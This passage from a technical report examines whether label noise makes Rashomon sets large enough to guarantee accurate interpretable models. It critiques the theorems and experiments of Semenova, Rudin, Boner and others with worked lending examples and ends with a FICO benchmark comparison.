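Here $|R|$ is the number of models in the true Rashomon set and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the loss among them. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but accounts for the variance.

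Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, the set contains a million models, and $\delta$ is 1 percent. If the largest variance is 0.09, no model in the set has a true error more than 7.0 points above its training error. If noise raises the variance to 0.192, the limit rises to 9.6 points.

A higher limit does not prove that the actual gap is larger. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 9.6 points for the same set at every noise level, so above 20 percent, more noise raises the best available limit only if the set grows. Semenova and colleagues offer their bound as motivation and acknowledge that nobody can calculate it in practice because it depends on true risks. The evidence that noise worsens generalization is mostly experimental.

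### The analyst's choice

They trained CART trees on four real datasets, adding up to 25 percent label noise and repeating each noise level 25 times. At a fixed tree depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew as noise increased. When they used cross-validation to choose the depth, they got shallower trees on noisier data. They also used it to choose among boosted ensembles of 5 to 150 trees, and got smaller ensembles on noisier data.

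This shows what a careful analyst would do, but not that the resulting model would be readable. An analyst who reduces a boosted model from 150 trees to 50 has followed the third step and still has a black box. Analysts can also ignore the noise, and Semenova and colleagues themselves complain that practitioners often use complicated black boxes on noisy data.

If the analyst does switch to small trees, however, cross-validation has already shown that they predict at least as well as the larger ones. That is direct evidence that an accurate simple model exists, which is most of the argument's conclusion. The Rashomon ratio matters only for the further claim that an even simpler model might do as well.

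### Why the ratio rises in a simpler class

The theorem for the fourth step applies to decision trees that use yes-or-no features and are full, meaning that every path has the same length $d$. It has two main assumptions. First, every leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set classifies at least $\theta n$ more records correctly than incorrectly, where $\theta$ is the tolerance. Second, there are at least $d$ "bad" features, meaning that no tree built only from them is in the set. If the number of features is also below $2^{2^d}$, then by the theorem the Rashomon ratio is smaller at depth $d+1$ than at depth $d$.

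The proof counts trees. Each leaf can have either label, but under the first assumption only one of the two keeps the tree in the Rashomon set. A full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, so at most one of its $2^{2^d}$ labellings keeps it in the set. For ten features, seven of them bad, the proof's formulas give these numbers.

| Depth | All full trees | Trees the proof counts as near-best | Share |
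|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,960 | 558 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 849 million | 3.2 million | 0.37% |
| 4 | $1.3\times10^{18}$ | $1.9\times10^{13}$ | 0.0015% |

A lender who switches from trees of depth four to trees of depth two raises the ratio almost 3,000-fold but has far fewer good trees to choose from. The ratio rises because the simpler class leaves out a huge number of bad trees, most of them reasonable trees with absurd leaf labels. The increase is therefore very weak evidence about whether an even simpler tree would be accurate.

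The proof also has a gap, although the theorem may still be true. The second assumption excludes trees that use only bad features, but the proof counts every other tree with sensible labels as near-best. A tree with one good feature near the bottom and bad features everywhere else may be quite inaccurate. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit on each ratio, and comparing two upper limits doesn't show which ratio is larger.

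The first assumption is much stronger than it looks. The number of correct classifications minus the number of incorrect ones, summed over all leaves, is $n(1-2\hat L)$, where $\hat L$ is the tree's training error. If each leaf must contribute at least $\theta n$, the tree can have at most $(1-2\hat L)/\theta$ leaves. At a tolerance of $\theta = 0.05$, the limit is 16 leaves, or depth four, when the error is 10 percent, and nine leaves, or depth three, when it is 26 percent. Semenova and colleagues write that both assumptions typically hold in practice, but noise makes the first harder to satisfy.

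Their experiments support the pattern more convincingly than the proof does. They measured ratios on 19 datasets, using trees on 14 of them and linear models on six (so one dataset apparently appears twice). For the trees, they increased the maximum depth from one to seven and used an algorithm called TreeFARMS to list every near-best tree at a tolerance of 5 percent. For the linear models, they allowed one to four non-zero coefficients and a tolerance of 3 percent. They counted patterns, meaning the different lists of predictions the models can produce on the data, because linear models have real-valued coefficients and cannot be counted one by one. Both kinds of ratio fell as the models became more complex.

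### Ridge regression

They also prove a more direct result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of $C$ times the sum of the squared weights. Here the noise is in the features. On average, adding random noise of variance $\lambda$ to every feature has the same effect as raising the penalty from $C$ to $C+\lambda$. With $m$ features, the Rashomon ratio is

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{L_{\max}}\right)^{m/2}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\frac{C+\lambda}{s_i^2+C+\lambda}},$$

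where $L_{\max}$ is the highest loss a model may have and still count as part of the hypothesis space, and the numbers $s_i$ (the singular values of the data) describe how widely the records spread in different directions. Every factor in the product grows with $\lambda$, so the ratio grows too.

The ratio again rises because its denominator, the volume of the hypothesis space, shrinks. For example, if there is one feature, $s_1$ is 1, and noise raises $C+\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, the volume of the Rashomon set falls by 26 percent but the volume of the hypothesis space falls by 68 percent, so the ratio more than doubles. An appendix to the paper states that the volume of the Rashomon set shrinks. A ridge penalty also makes weights small without making them zero, so a model with 50 features still uses all of them.

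### Noise when the hypothesis space stays the same

A better argument for noise doesn't involve the analyst at all. According to a theorem in the 2022 paper, random label noise cannot shrink the true Rashomon set in expectation. The formula for the noisy error rate shows why. For any model $f$ and the best model $f^*$,

$$L_\rho(f)-L_\rho(f^*) = (1-2\rho)\,\big(L(f)-L(f^*)\big).$$

Random label noise raises every error rate below one half and shrinks the differences between models. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, a five-point difference in error becomes a three-point difference, so a Rashomon set with a five-point tolerance on the noisy data includes every model within 8.3 points of the best on the original data. If 40 percent are flipped, the same tolerance includes every model within 25 points. Simple models that were slightly too inaccurate for the set on the original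 data can therefore enter it.

The Rashomon set grows with noise only if the tolerance stays constant. The best model's advantage over a coin flip shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\rho$. If the lender accepts any model that keeps at least 90 percent of that advantage, the same models qualify at every noise level.

Holding the tolerance constant is still reasonable because, with the records available, noise makes more models practically indistinguishable from the best one. Noise shrinks the difference in accuracy between two models but not the number of cases on which they disagree, so chance obscures the difference more. At 20 percent noise, a lender needs about 2.8 times as many records as without noise to tell which model is better, and at 40 percent about 25 times as many.

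But simple models may enter the Rashomon set only when the data are so noisy that no model is worth using. In the parity example, every small tree is wrong half the time at any noise level, while parity is wrong with probability $\rho$. At a tolerance of five percentage points, the small trees enter the set once $\rho$ reaches 45 percent, when even the best possible model is wrong 45 percent of the time.

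The 2022 paper also conjectures that the true Rashomon set grows when noise makes two bell-shaped groups of cases overlap more, which it supports with numerical checks but does not prove. A small calculation suggests that the effect depends on the kind of noise. Suppose a lender predicts default below some cut-off on a credit score, and the average scores of defaulters and repayers are two units apart. If the standard deviation within each group rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the range of cut-offs whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best widens from 0.94 to 1.33 to 3.24 units. If instead the standard deviation stays at 1 and the averages move from four units apart to two and then to one, the range narrows from 1.87 to 1.33 and then widens to 1.62. So margin noise, which always raises the variance of the loss, can shrink the set of good cut-offs.

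### Pattern diversity

Semenova and colleagues propose a shorter route that also skips the analyst's choice. They argue that noise makes the models in the Rashomon set disagree more, and that a more diverse set is more likely to include simple models. To measure this, they define pattern diversity as the average share of records on which two patterns from the Rashomon set differ. Each pattern counts once, so a thousand trees with identical predictions add nothing. If $a_i$ is the share of patterns that classify record $i$ correctly, they prove that

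$$\text{diversity} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i(1-a_i).$$

Suppose there are four borrowers and three patterns. All three patterns are correct for two of the borrowers, and two of the three are correct for each of the other two borrowers. The diversity is $\tfrac{2}{4}\left(\tfrac{2}{9}+\tfrac{2}{9}\right)$, or about 0.22. Diversity is highest when the patterns split evenly on every borrower.

They also prove an upper limit on diversity, which rises with label noise:

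$$\text{diversity} \le 2(\hat L+\theta)(1-\hat L-\theta)+2\theta,$$

where $\hat L$ is the lowest training error. With a tolerance of five points, the limit is 0.355 at an error of 10 percent and 0.528 at an error of 26 percent. But $a_i(1-a_i)$ is never more than a quarter, so diversity can never exceed 0.5. At this tolerance, the limit is therefore uninformative for any dataset on which the best training error is above about 23 percent, and the FICO credit data are among these. The authors concede that they have no lower limit, which is what a proof that noise increases diversity would need.

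They therefore tested the claim on 12 datasets, using sparse trees of depth four. They flipped up to 25 percent of the labels, made 25 random draws at each noise level, and recomputed the whole Rashomon set for each draw. On average, the number of trees in the set and the number of patterns both rose with noise. The hypothesis space stayed the same, so a shrinking denominator cannot explain this result. Diversity rose on most datasets but stayed about the same on FICO and on a dataset about visits to bars. They suggest these two datasets were already very noisy.

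This experiment is the best evidence in the paper that noise enlarges Rashomon sets, but it doesn't show that the additional trees were simpler than the ones already in the sets. Similarly, according to the slides for the 2023 paper, noise leads to larger Rashomon ratios, but larger ratios only correlate with the existence of simpler models.

### How much simpler the best model becomes

The 2023 paper gives no estimate of how much simplification to expect from a given amount of noise. In 2024, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, supplied one for methods that minimize the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the size of the model. Size can mean the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list or the terms in a scoring system. Their main theorem is that

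$$\arg\min_f\,\big[L_\rho(f)+\lambda\,\text{size}(f)\big] = \arg\min_f\,\Big[L(f)+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}\,\text{size}(f)\Big].$$

The proof substitutes $(1-2\rho)L(f)+\rho$ for the noisy error, drops the constant and divides by $1-2\rho$. With 20 percent noise, a penalty of 0.01 per leaf has the same effect as a penalty of 0.0167 on clean data. The best model under noise is therefore either as large and as accurate on clean data as the best model without noise, or smaller and less accurate.

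For example, suppose an eight-leaf tree has an error of 10 percent on clean data and a four-leaf tree has 15 percent. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, error plus penalty is 0.18 for the larger tree and 0.19 for the smaller one, so the method picks the larger tree. With 20 percent noise, the errors rise to 26 and 29 percent and the totals to 0.34 and 0.33, so the method picks the smaller tree. The smaller tree still makes three more mistakes per 100 borrowers on the noisy outcomes.

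The theorem shows that a fixed penalty on complexity has more influence when noise makes the differences in error between models smaller. It does not show that accuracy and simplicity stop conflicting under noise. If the penalty is zero, noise doesn't change which model is best.

The tests suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small. Boner and colleagues fitted the best sparse trees to four datasets about re-arrest and four about credit, at noise levels from zero to 30 percent. Without added noise, the trees had between four and ten leaves and, according to the team's conference slides, matched black-box accuracy. As noise increased, the number of leaves fell about as the theorem predicts, while accuracy on clean test data changed very little.

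The researchers combined 250 random draws of the noise into one dataset to approximate its average effect, so the agreement with the theorem mainly checks an algebraic identity. A lender has only one draw, and the researchers warn that with small samples the best tree may then differ from the theorem's prediction. The theorem also requires the same noise rate everywhere. If outcomes are much noisier for self-employed borrowers than for salaried ones, no single larger penalty reproduces the effect of the noise.

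They also prove that the models that noise brings into the Rashomon set tend to be simple, when the loss that defines the set includes the size penalty. If the best clean model does badly enough on the noisy data, every model that joins the set is smaller than it. In a test on nine real datasets about re-arrest and finance, the trees in the Rashomon sets had fewer leaves as noise increased. The chart lists 905 trees without added noise, 919 at 10 percent noise, 868 at 20 percent and 417 at 30 percent. If these are complete counts, noise made the trees simpler without making the sets larger, which is possible because the heavier effective penalty also pushes larger trees out.

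Boner and colleagues argue that, without a size penalty, noise increases the number of good features. They measure a feature by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. On data with equal numbers of both, 20 percent noise reduces an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.68 and one of 0.70 to about 0.62. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.06, so the second feature may now count as nearly as good as the first. They prove that, with enough added noise, more trees use at least one good feature and have sensible leaf labels. Their experiments suggest that this larger collection of trees usually contains the Rashomon set. This doesn't prove that the Rashomon set grows, because the collection can grow while the Rashomon set stays the same size.

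### Causes that fade with more data

Noise is one of several causes of the Rashomon effect, and some of them do not help interpretability. In the working manuscript *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes into three groups.

| Cause | Examples | With more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Small samples, noisy outcomes | Fades |
| Structural | Loss functions with several minima, features nobody recorded | Persists |
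| Procedural | Random starting points, early stopping, restrictions on the model class | Depends on the analyst's choices |

The distinction matters for a lender who chooses a small tree because 1,000 records are too few to tell whether a forest performs better. If the forest is really two points better, the difference will probably be clear once the business has grown and has 100,000 records, and the tree will no longer be one of the best models.

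Parikh places noise entirely in the first group, which seems wrong if the tolerance is fixed. With unlimited data and 20 percent noise, a tolerance of five points still admits every model within 8.3 points of the best on noise-free outcomes. More data removes the uncertainty about which models those are. The multiplicity due to noise vanishes in the limit only if the lender also reduces the tolerance as records accumulate.

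Structural causes of large Rashomon sets persist longer as data accumulate, but the additional models they produce are often no easier to interpret. For example, reordering the ten units in one layer of a neural network gives 3,628,800 parameter settings that compute exactly the same function, and none is easier to read than the others. Unrecorded features, by contrast, can leave several different explanations equally consistent with the data, however many records there are. Some of these explanations may be simple, but the mathematics does not guarantee that any will be.

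Parikh also points out that restricting the model class can enlarge or shrink the Rashomon set. Many rough approximations may tie for best if the restriction excludes the true model, while fewer models may remain if it keeps the true model and removes poor alternatives. This is another reason not to treat the rising ratio in the fourth step as evidence that good simple models are plentiful.

### What the Rashomon set adds to ordinary reasoning

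The trade-off between bias and variance already gave statisticians a reason to prefer simple models for noisy data, without any appeal to Rashomon sets. Dziugaite and colleagues describe it as the balance between approximation error and estimation error. Suppose the best black box has an error of 10 percent on clean data and the best small tree 12 percent. If choosing each model using 1,000 records adds three percentage points to the black box's error and one to the tree's, both end up at 13 percent. With 20 percent noise, the best possible errors rise to 26 and 27.2 percent. Even if the added errors stay the same, the tree now has the lower error, at 28.2 percent against 29 percent.

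Semenova and colleagues do not deny this. They write that practitioners who understand the trade-off naturally move towards interpretable models under noise, and they present their four steps as an explanation of how that happens. They also reply that most practitioners haven't learned this, and that an analyst only needs to suspect some noise, not measure it. The last reply is weak because almost every dataset has some noise, including those on which large models clearly do better.

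Bias–variance reasoning only justifies using a simple class of models. The Rashomon set mainly adds a choice of models within that class, which was also the benefit of a large set in Theorem 7. The experiments on 12 datasets suggest that noise increases this choice among small trees.

Rudin, in *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, the abstract for a 2024 talk, makes the stronger claim that in many cases adding complexity "simply cannot work". This is correct once a simple model has reached the lowest error possible given the noise. Boner and colleagues argue that predictions of re-arrest are probably close to that limit, because too many chance events happen in the two or three years between the prediction and the outcome. But a court can't tell from the noisiness of outcomes alone whether a simple model has reached the limit. The limit also depends on the features. If a lender starts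 recording job losses, for example, some of what was noise becomes predictable.

The source of the noise also affects how much a small loss of accuracy matters. If borrowers default because of unpredictable events, the noisy outcomes are real, and the tree in the example above is, at its best, only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the best black box. If clerks recorded outcomes wrongly, the tree still makes two more real mistakes per 100 borrowers than the black box, and a test on the faulty records would understate the difference.

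## How large Rashomon sets are when measured

If the argument from noise is right, Rashomon sets should be large on many real datasets. In a 2022 paper, Semenova and colleagues measured their size on 38 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine learning data. The subjects include credit card defaults, breast cancer, banknotes and handwritten digits. Most of the datasets are small. In the paper's list, 22 of the 38 have fewer than 1,000 records, although the largest has 245,057.

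### Five algorithms and one stand-in class

The complex class in this experiment contains every model that five common algorithms can produce: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between the two outcomes). The researchers tuned all five to limit overfitting. They treated logistic regression and CART as simpler methods and the other three as complex.

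Nobody can measure a Rashomon set in such a mixed class, so the researchers measured it among full decision trees of depth seven, which have 128 leaves. These trees are easy to sample and can divide the inputs finely enough to imitate many other models. The researchers say the trees suited these datasets but might not suit others, such as images. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of the five algorithms achieved. They then checked whether the five algorithms performed alike on the datasets with many good trees.

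### How importance sampling works

Drawing trees completely at random would almost never produce a good one. A random tree has a random label on each of its 128 leaves, and a particular set of labels comes up only once in $2^{128}$ draws, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a more promising distribution and then correcting for the advantage. Here the researchers chose each tree's questions at random but gave each leaf the label that fits its training records best. They drew 250,000 trees for each of five or ten folds of the data. The estimate is then

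$$\hat R_{\text{ratio}} \approx (\text{share of sampled trees that are good}) \times 2^{-128}.$$

For trees of depth two, which have four leaves, the correction would be $2^{-4}$, or one in 16. If 30 percent of the sampled trees were good, the estimated ratio would be 1.9 percent.

The estimate is too low if other labellings are also good, because the method never draws them. The iris dataset, for example, has 100 records, so at least 28 of the 128 leaves are empty. The labels on empty leaves don't affect the training error, so each good tree has at least $2^{28}$, or 268 million, equally good versions, and the sampler counts only one. The actual ratio for the iris data is therefore at least 268 million times the published estimate. The researchers acknowledge that a different sampling method might give a different size. More draws by the same method would still miss the other labellings,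 though the researchers write that drawing a huge number of trees would resolve the difference.

### What they found

The highest estimate was $2.9\times10^{-37}$ percent. The researchers call ratios of around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ percent large, and ratios of $10^{-40}$ percent or less small. By this standard, 15 datasets had large ratios and 16 had small ones, including 13 for which none of the sampled trees were good.

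Dividing each estimate by $2^{-128}$ recovers the share of sampled trees that were good, which is easier to interpret.

| Dataset | Estimated Rashomon ratio | Share of sampled trees that were good |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | $2.9\times10^{-37}$ % | 100% |
| Congressional votes | $2.2\times10^{-37}$ % | 75% |
| Mammographic masses | $1.4\times10^{-37}$ % | 47% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | $1.1\times10^{-38}$ % | 3.6% |
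| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | $2.5\times10^{-39}$ % | 0.8% |
| Banknotes | $8.9\times10^{-41}$ % | 0.03% |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | below $1.2\times10^{-42}$ % | below 0.0004% |

A "large" ratio thus means that at least 3 percent of trees with random questions and sensible labels came within five points of the best algorithm. That share is more impressive than the ratios themselves, which are tiny mainly because almost all ways of labelling 128 leaves are absurd.

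On every dataset with a large Rashomon ratio, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five points of one another, and each algorithm's test accuracy was within about five points of its own training accuracy. The votes dataset had a large ratio even though its outcomes are not very noisy, so noise is not the only source of large ratios.

The converse did not hold, because all five algorithms were accurate on the banknotes and on the digits 4 and 9 even though the ratios were small. The researchers suggest that plentiful data or the quality of the features may explain such cases. A random question about the digits usually concerns an uninformative pixel, so a random tree is inaccurate even if a carefully chosen one would be accurate.

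They also used the breast cancer data to test how the features affect the ratio. As they removed the least relevant features, the ratio rose until about six features were left, then fell. Adding columns of random noise lowered the ratio, and adding copies of the best features raised it. A lender could therefore raise the ratio by entering the late-payments column several times, even though this adds no new rules.

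### How much this supports the argument

The researchers recommend running several standard algorithms and, if they perform alike without overfitting, searching for a simpler model, because the Rashomon set is then probably large. But similar performance did not mean a large Rashomon set for the banknotes or the digits. The advice is still sensible, for a reason that has little to do with the size of the set. If logistic regression does as well as boosted trees, the lender already knows that a fairly simple model is accurate and has reason to look for an even simpler one.

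The experiment's design partly guarantees even the direction that held. If 3 percent of trees with random questions come within five points of the best algorithm, then CART will almost certainly do so too, because it chooses its questions to fit the data. The tolerance is also as wide as the performance difference that the researchers count as similar. Logistic regression is a more independent test because it is not a tree, and it also stayed within about five points.

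A tolerance of five percentage points is large for a lender. In the invented table of ten models, the one-question rule about late payments would count as near-best at this tolerance, although it makes 47 more mistakes per 1,000 borrowers than the boosted trees. With 300 records, chance alone typically shifts a measured accuracy of 75 percent by about 2.5 points.

A wide tolerance can also produce a large ratio on data where the features hardly help. A tree with the best label on each leaf never does worse on the training data than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. If the best algorithm beats that constant prediction by at most five percentage points, every sampled tree counts as near-best and the estimated ratio is exactly $2^{-128}$, or $2.9\times10^{-37}$ percent. The credit card data, a dataset about students and one about survival all have this value. The constant prediction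 may therefore be among the near-best models for them, in which case it would be unsurprising, and not very useful, that a simple near-best model exists.

These three estimates also depend heavily on how the researchers tuned the algorithms. When they removed the limits on overfitting, the five algorithms could fit the training data much more closely, so fewer trees came within five points of the best. All three ratios fell from the highest possible estimate to below the smallest detectable one. The ratios for the votes and mammographic data fell by only about half, so the evidence from those datasets is more robust.

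Finally, the experiment provides little evidence about readable models. The researchers tuned the depth of the CART trees but did not require them to be small enough to read, and logistic regression may use hundreds of features. The estimate was nonzero for 25 of the 38 datasets, which means the sampler found at least one good tree for each. These trees had at most 128 leaves and came within five points of the best algorithm on the training data, but 128 leaves are far too many for most people to follow.

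### Comparing the measurements with Theorem 6

At the highest measured ratio, Theorem 6, which treats the simple class as a random draw, requires about $1.8\times10^{39}$ simple models for 99 percent confidence, by this report's arithmetic. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are again enough trees of depth five but not of depth four.

The banknotes ratio counts as small, but it raises the requirement only to about $6\times10^{42}$, which trees of depth five still meet easily. So although the difference between the large and small measured ratios mattered a lot in the experiment, it hardly affects what the theorem predicts for trees of this kind.

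The comparison has several weaknesses. The theorem is about true risk, but the experiments measured training error. The figure of 20 features is only an illustration, since the real datasets have between 3 and 784. The sampler underestimates the ratios, so the actual requirements may be much lower.

The most serious problem is that small trees are not a random sample of larger ones. A tree of depth four has only 16 labels to get right, while a tree of depth seven has 128. If 1 percent of depth-four trees with sensible labels were good, there would be about $3\times10^{17}$ good trees of that depth, even though the theorem's condition fails there. So neither the condition's success at depth five nor its failure at depth four is much evidence about whether good trees exist at those depths.

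### The claim that ratios exceed 10 percent

The 2022 paper does not report the ratios that Parikh attributes to it in the 2026 manuscript on the causes of the Rashomon effect. He writes that it found ratios above 10 percent "for stringent tolerance values across benchmark datasets", and concludes that simple alternatives are then highly probable. The 2022 paper's highest ratio for a benchmark dataset is about $3\times10^{37}$ times smaller than 10 percent, and its tolerance of five points is not stringent.

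Parikh doesn't name the class of models he has in mind. He may be referring to the share of sampled trees that were good before the correction for leaf labels, which was above 10 percent on eight of the 38 datasets. That share leaves out nearly all the bad trees, so it is not a Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven.

A very small model class can also have a high Rashomon ratio. In the earlier credit-score example, when the two groups' averages are two units apart and the standard deviation is one, the cut-offs within five percentage points of the best accuracy span 1.33 units. If the lender considers a range of four units, the Rashomon ratio is 33 percent. However, every model in this class is already simple, so the high ratio isn't needed to show that an accurate simple model exists.

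The ratio depends strongly on the class in real data too. In the 2019 version of their paper, Semenova and colleagues made the class steadily larger on 52 datasets, using deeper trees for classification and higher-degree polynomials for regression. On all 52, the lowest training error first fell while the ratio grew or stayed about the same, and once the error levelled off, the ratio fell. They suggest choosing the class at this turning point, which often predicted well on new data. They wrote in 2023 that Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular datasets in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. That description means little unless the class is stated, because the same data can give a ratio of several percent for shallow trees and $10^{-37}$ percent for deep ones.

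### Measures of disagreement

Other researchers measure how much the good models disagree instead of how many there are. Parikh attributes two such measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, to a 2020 paper by Marx, Calmon and Ustun. Ambiguity is the share of people who get conflicting predictions from models in the Rashomon set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change after switching from a reference model to another model in the set.

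Suppose a lender uses boosted trees and has two other near-best models. The first disagrees with the boosted trees about borrowers 1 to 20, and the second about borrowers 11 to 40. With 1,000 borrowers, the ambiguity is 4 percent, because 40 borrowers get conflicting predictions. The discrepancy is 3 percent, because switching to either one of the other models changes at most 30 predictions. Parikh reports that Marx and colleagues found more than 10 percent of individuals were classified differently depending on the model chosen. This is a share of people, so it does not support the claim about a ratio above 10 percent either.

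Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon introduced in 2022, applies to models that predict probabilities. It treats the choice of model as the input to a communication channel and the predicted outcome as the output, and measures in bits how much the input can affect the output. The capacity for a borrower is zero if every good model gives the same probability of default, one bit if the models' probabilities range from 0 to 100 percent, and about 0.28 bits if they range from 20 to 80 percent.

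The pattern Rashomon ratio counts distinct lists of predictions instead of models. As Semenova and colleagues define it, it is

$$\frac{\text{number of prediction lists that good models produce}}{\text{number of prediction lists that all models in the class produce}}.$$

This corrects for the duplicates that inflate an ordinary count, such as trees that ask the same questions in a different order.

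None of these measures shows whether any of the good models is interpretable, because they depend only on predictions. They don't distinguish a four-leaf tree from a formula with ten thousand terms if the two make the same predictions.

The parity example shows how badly these measures can mislead about whether a simple, accurate model exists. Suppose the data contain each of the 1,024 possible inputs once. At a tolerance of five percentage points, for each input, some near-parity function in the Rashomon set is wrong, so the ambiguity is 100 percent and the capacity is one bit for every input. The pattern Rashomon ratio is almost 1 if the class contains only the near-parity functions and the depth-three trees, as before, but almost 0 if it contains every possible function. Yet no small tree is anywhere near accurate enough to belong to the set. Conversely, if a two-leaf tree predicts every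 outcome perfectly and the tolerance is zero, then ambiguity, discrepancy and capacity are all zero, because every model in the set makes the same predictions on the data.

### What determines the size of the set

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the size of what they call the largest possible Rashomon set. They place no restriction on the models, so with $N$ records a model is any list of $N$ yes-or-no predictions, and there are $2^N$ models. They compare each model with the best possible rule, which uses each borrower's true probability of default $p_i$ to predict the more likely outcome.

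Changing that rule's prediction for one borrower adds $w_i = |2p_i-1|$ expected mistakes. If a borrower has a 45 percent chance of defaulting, the change adds only 0.1 expected mistakes, but if the chance is 5 percent, it adds 0.9. A model belongs to the set if these costs, added up over all the changed predictions and divided by $N$, are at most the tolerance $\epsilon$. For large $N$, the number of models in the set grows like $B(\epsilon)^N$, where

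$$\log B(\epsilon) = \int_0^\epsilon C(x)\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 \frac{w f(w)}{1+e^{C(x)w}}\,dw = x.$$

Here $f$ describes how the costs are distributed among borrowers, and the second equation determines $C(x)$. The formula holds if costs of every size between 0 and 1 occur and the tolerance is less than half the average cost.

The number of records, the tolerance, and how many cases are close to a coin flip therefore determine the size of the set. Dai and colleagues found that a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants behaves almost as if all costs between 0 and 1 were equally common. Under that assumption, $B$ is about 1.29 at a tolerance of two percentage points, so the set contains about $10^{111}$ models. At a tolerance of one percentage point, it contains about $10^{79}$.

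The set at two points is enormous, but it is only about one part in $10^{190}$ of all possible models. With more records, the number of good models rises exponentially while their share of all possible models falls exponentially. The Rashomon set can therefore grow or shrink with more data, depending on whether one measures it by number or by share.

The formula also supports the claim that noise enlarges the set when the tolerance is fixed. Flipping 20 percent of labels at random reduces the penalty for each change by 40 percent, so the same tolerance allows more changes. In the example with 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of two points, the number of good models rises from about $10^{111}$ to $10^{143}$. Parikh adds that wide gaps between classes reduce multiplicity, and gives the handwritten digits as an example. The 2022 measurements don't fit this claim well, because the easily separated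 digits 0 and 1 had a large ratio, while the sampler found no good tree for 4 and 9.

Dai and colleagues also calculate how often the models in the set change a prediction. If changing it raises the expected error for that case by $w$, the share of models that do so is $1/(1+e^{C(\epsilon)w})$. In the example where these increases are evenly distributed and the tolerance is two points, half of the models change the prediction for a borrower with a 50 percent chance of defaulting. About 22 percent do so for a borrower with a 40 percent chance, and 0.6 percent for one with a 10 percent chance.

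On real data, they estimated the true probabilities with logistic regression. At a tolerance of two percentage points, the average model changed 12 percent of predictions for the German loan data, 7 percent for the Adult census dataset and 5 percent for a health dataset. These shares are well above two percent because most of the changes are for people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

They also prove that, in large datasets, the average model in the set is almost as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. A lender who picks a model from the set at random should therefore expect it to be about two points less accurate than the best possible rule. A simple model in the set need not be that much worse, because it isn't picked at random.

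Almost all the models in this set are arbitrary lists of changes that no short rule could describe. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may never find some of them. There are only 2.6 billion depth-three trees on ten yes-or-no features, so a set of $10^{111}$ models can easily contain none of these trees.

On the German and health data, Dai and colleagues could eliminate the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. They recommend searching for fair models deliberately, because randomly chosen models from the same Rashomon set were much less fair. The search is easy because each changed prediction reduces the difference between the groups by a known amount, so an algorithm can pick, one by one, the changes that reduce accuracy least. Simplicity can't be added up over borrowers like this, because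 changing one more prediction can turn a four-leaf tree into a rule with an exception, or remove the last exception from an otherwise simple rule.

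## Whether interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data

A lender can look for an accurate interpretable model without measuring any Rashomon set. It can train the best interpretable model and the best black box it can on the same records, then compare their test errors. Researchers have made this comparison on many tabular datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, additive models usually come within about one point of the strongest black boxes, with some clear exceptions. For numerical outcomes, such as prices, black boxes are often much more accurate.

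### The FICO credit data

Rudin and colleagues report the following test results over ten folds of the data from the 2018 lending contest. The AUC is again the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
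| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 |

The additive risk model turns groups of related features into sub-scores and then combines them into one risk. It has the highest average, but the error bars of most models overlap. Overlap alone doesn't show that two models are equally accurate, because wide enough bars always overlap.

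The ± figures are almost certainly standard deviations across folds. The dataset has roughly 10,000 records, so each fold has about 1,000, and chance alone makes accuracy vary by about 1.4 points from fold to fold. The average over ten folds varies less. On this reading, the additive model's lead of 1.5 points over the boosted trees has a standard error of about one point, so it could easily be luck. With 95 percent confidence, the additive model is at worst about half a point less accurate than the boosted trees. The true uncertainty is somewhat different, because the training sets overlap and both models are tested on the same hard cases. The random forest trails the additive model by 4.1 points, or about five standard errors, so that difference is real.

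The seven-leaf decision tree and a sparse additive model that uses 11 of the 23 features are both much smaller than the boosted trees and do about as well. The additive model reaches 72.4 percent in cross-validation, give or take 1.2 points, and an algorithm found it in 3.15 seconds. Two quite different readable forms therefore fit these data, since the tree relies entirely on interactions between features and the additive model has none. Rudin and colleagues also built scoring systems for this problem that fit on a single slide, according to an account of Rudin's keynote at a 2026 analytics conference.

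Rudin and her co-authors consider this case especially encouraging because the borrowers seem hard to predict and the organizers assumed that no interpretable model would be competitive. But the difficulty here is noise, since even the best model is wrong 26 percent of the time. By the argument from noise, simple models should do well on noisy data, so the FICO data are a favourable case. A harder test would use data that a black box predicts almost perfectly.

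### Re-arrest, and a result from 1993

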